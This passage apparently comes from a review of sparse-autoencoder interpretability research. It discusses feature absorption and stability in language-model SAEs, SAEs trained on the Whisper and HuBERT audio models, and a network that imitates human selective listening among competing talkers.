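| Large enough SAEs find both general and specific features | For word prefixes, places and species, every level was best recovered at one of the two largest sizes |

In some cases, a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. This conflicts with the usual view that larger dictionaries only split features more finely. It also differs from the spelling study by Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in larger SAEs. However, their SAEs worked on single tokens inside language models and may not have had suitable sparsity.

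The agreement between SAEs trained on different data is hard to explain if their features are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the features can't be divided further. Every dog is an animal in every data set, so a latent that merges "dog" with "animal" could also recur in SAEs trained on different data. The evidence makes it plausible that some common features are real and stable, but leaves open whether the many rarer ones are too.

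### Networks that process sound

Researchers can mix known sounds and then look inside an audio network, so these networks might seem to combine the advantages of both fields. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, and HuBERT, a speech model that learned by predicting hidden parts of recordings. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

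Some latents responded to recognisable sounds such as laughter or whispering. More than half had a counterpart with similar activity after retraining with a different random seed. This compares activity rather than direction, so it isn't comparable with the 30% for language models. Adjusting latents linked to false detections of speech reduced Whisper's false detections by 70% and barely affected its accuracy on real speech.

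Aparin and colleagues had to remove 19% to 27% of the latents, more than a thousand, to remove a concept such as a speaker's accent. They regard this as effective separation, but it means that a concept people would name with one word is spread very widely. They mixed noise and music into some of the recordings only to make training more robust, and didn't report whether the latents for a sound stay active when another sound is added.

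Other work has tested how a network handles mixtures, but without looking for the network's features. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening*, trained a network to follow one talker among others. The network first receives the target voice alone and stores its average response to that voice. It then receives a mixture, strengthens the parts of its response that were strong for the target voice, and identifies the word the target talker said in the middle of the excerpt.

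Nobody trained the network to imitate people, but it made similar mistakes. Both people and the network reported the wrong talker's word more often when the two talkers were of the same sex. When two people spoke at once, both also did worse if the researchers had shifted the partials away from whole-number multiples of a fundamental, and worse still if the speech was whispered. The network had apparently learned on its own to use harmonicity.

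Griffith and colleagues scored the network on the words it reported, so their results show that it can select a voice but don't show how its features divide the mixture. A unit might respond to a single voice, or to a pitch that both voices share. Since Griffith and colleagues had the separate recordings, a follow-up could play the network each voice alone and then both together, and compare an SAE's latents across the three conditions.

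Even that experiment wouldn't provide ground truth for the features. A network could have a feature for two people talking at once, which wouldn't appear in either recording alone, and it could fail to represent a quiet voice at all. In the study by Aparin and colleagues, Whisper's features also didn't match HuBERT's, even though both models processed the same speech.
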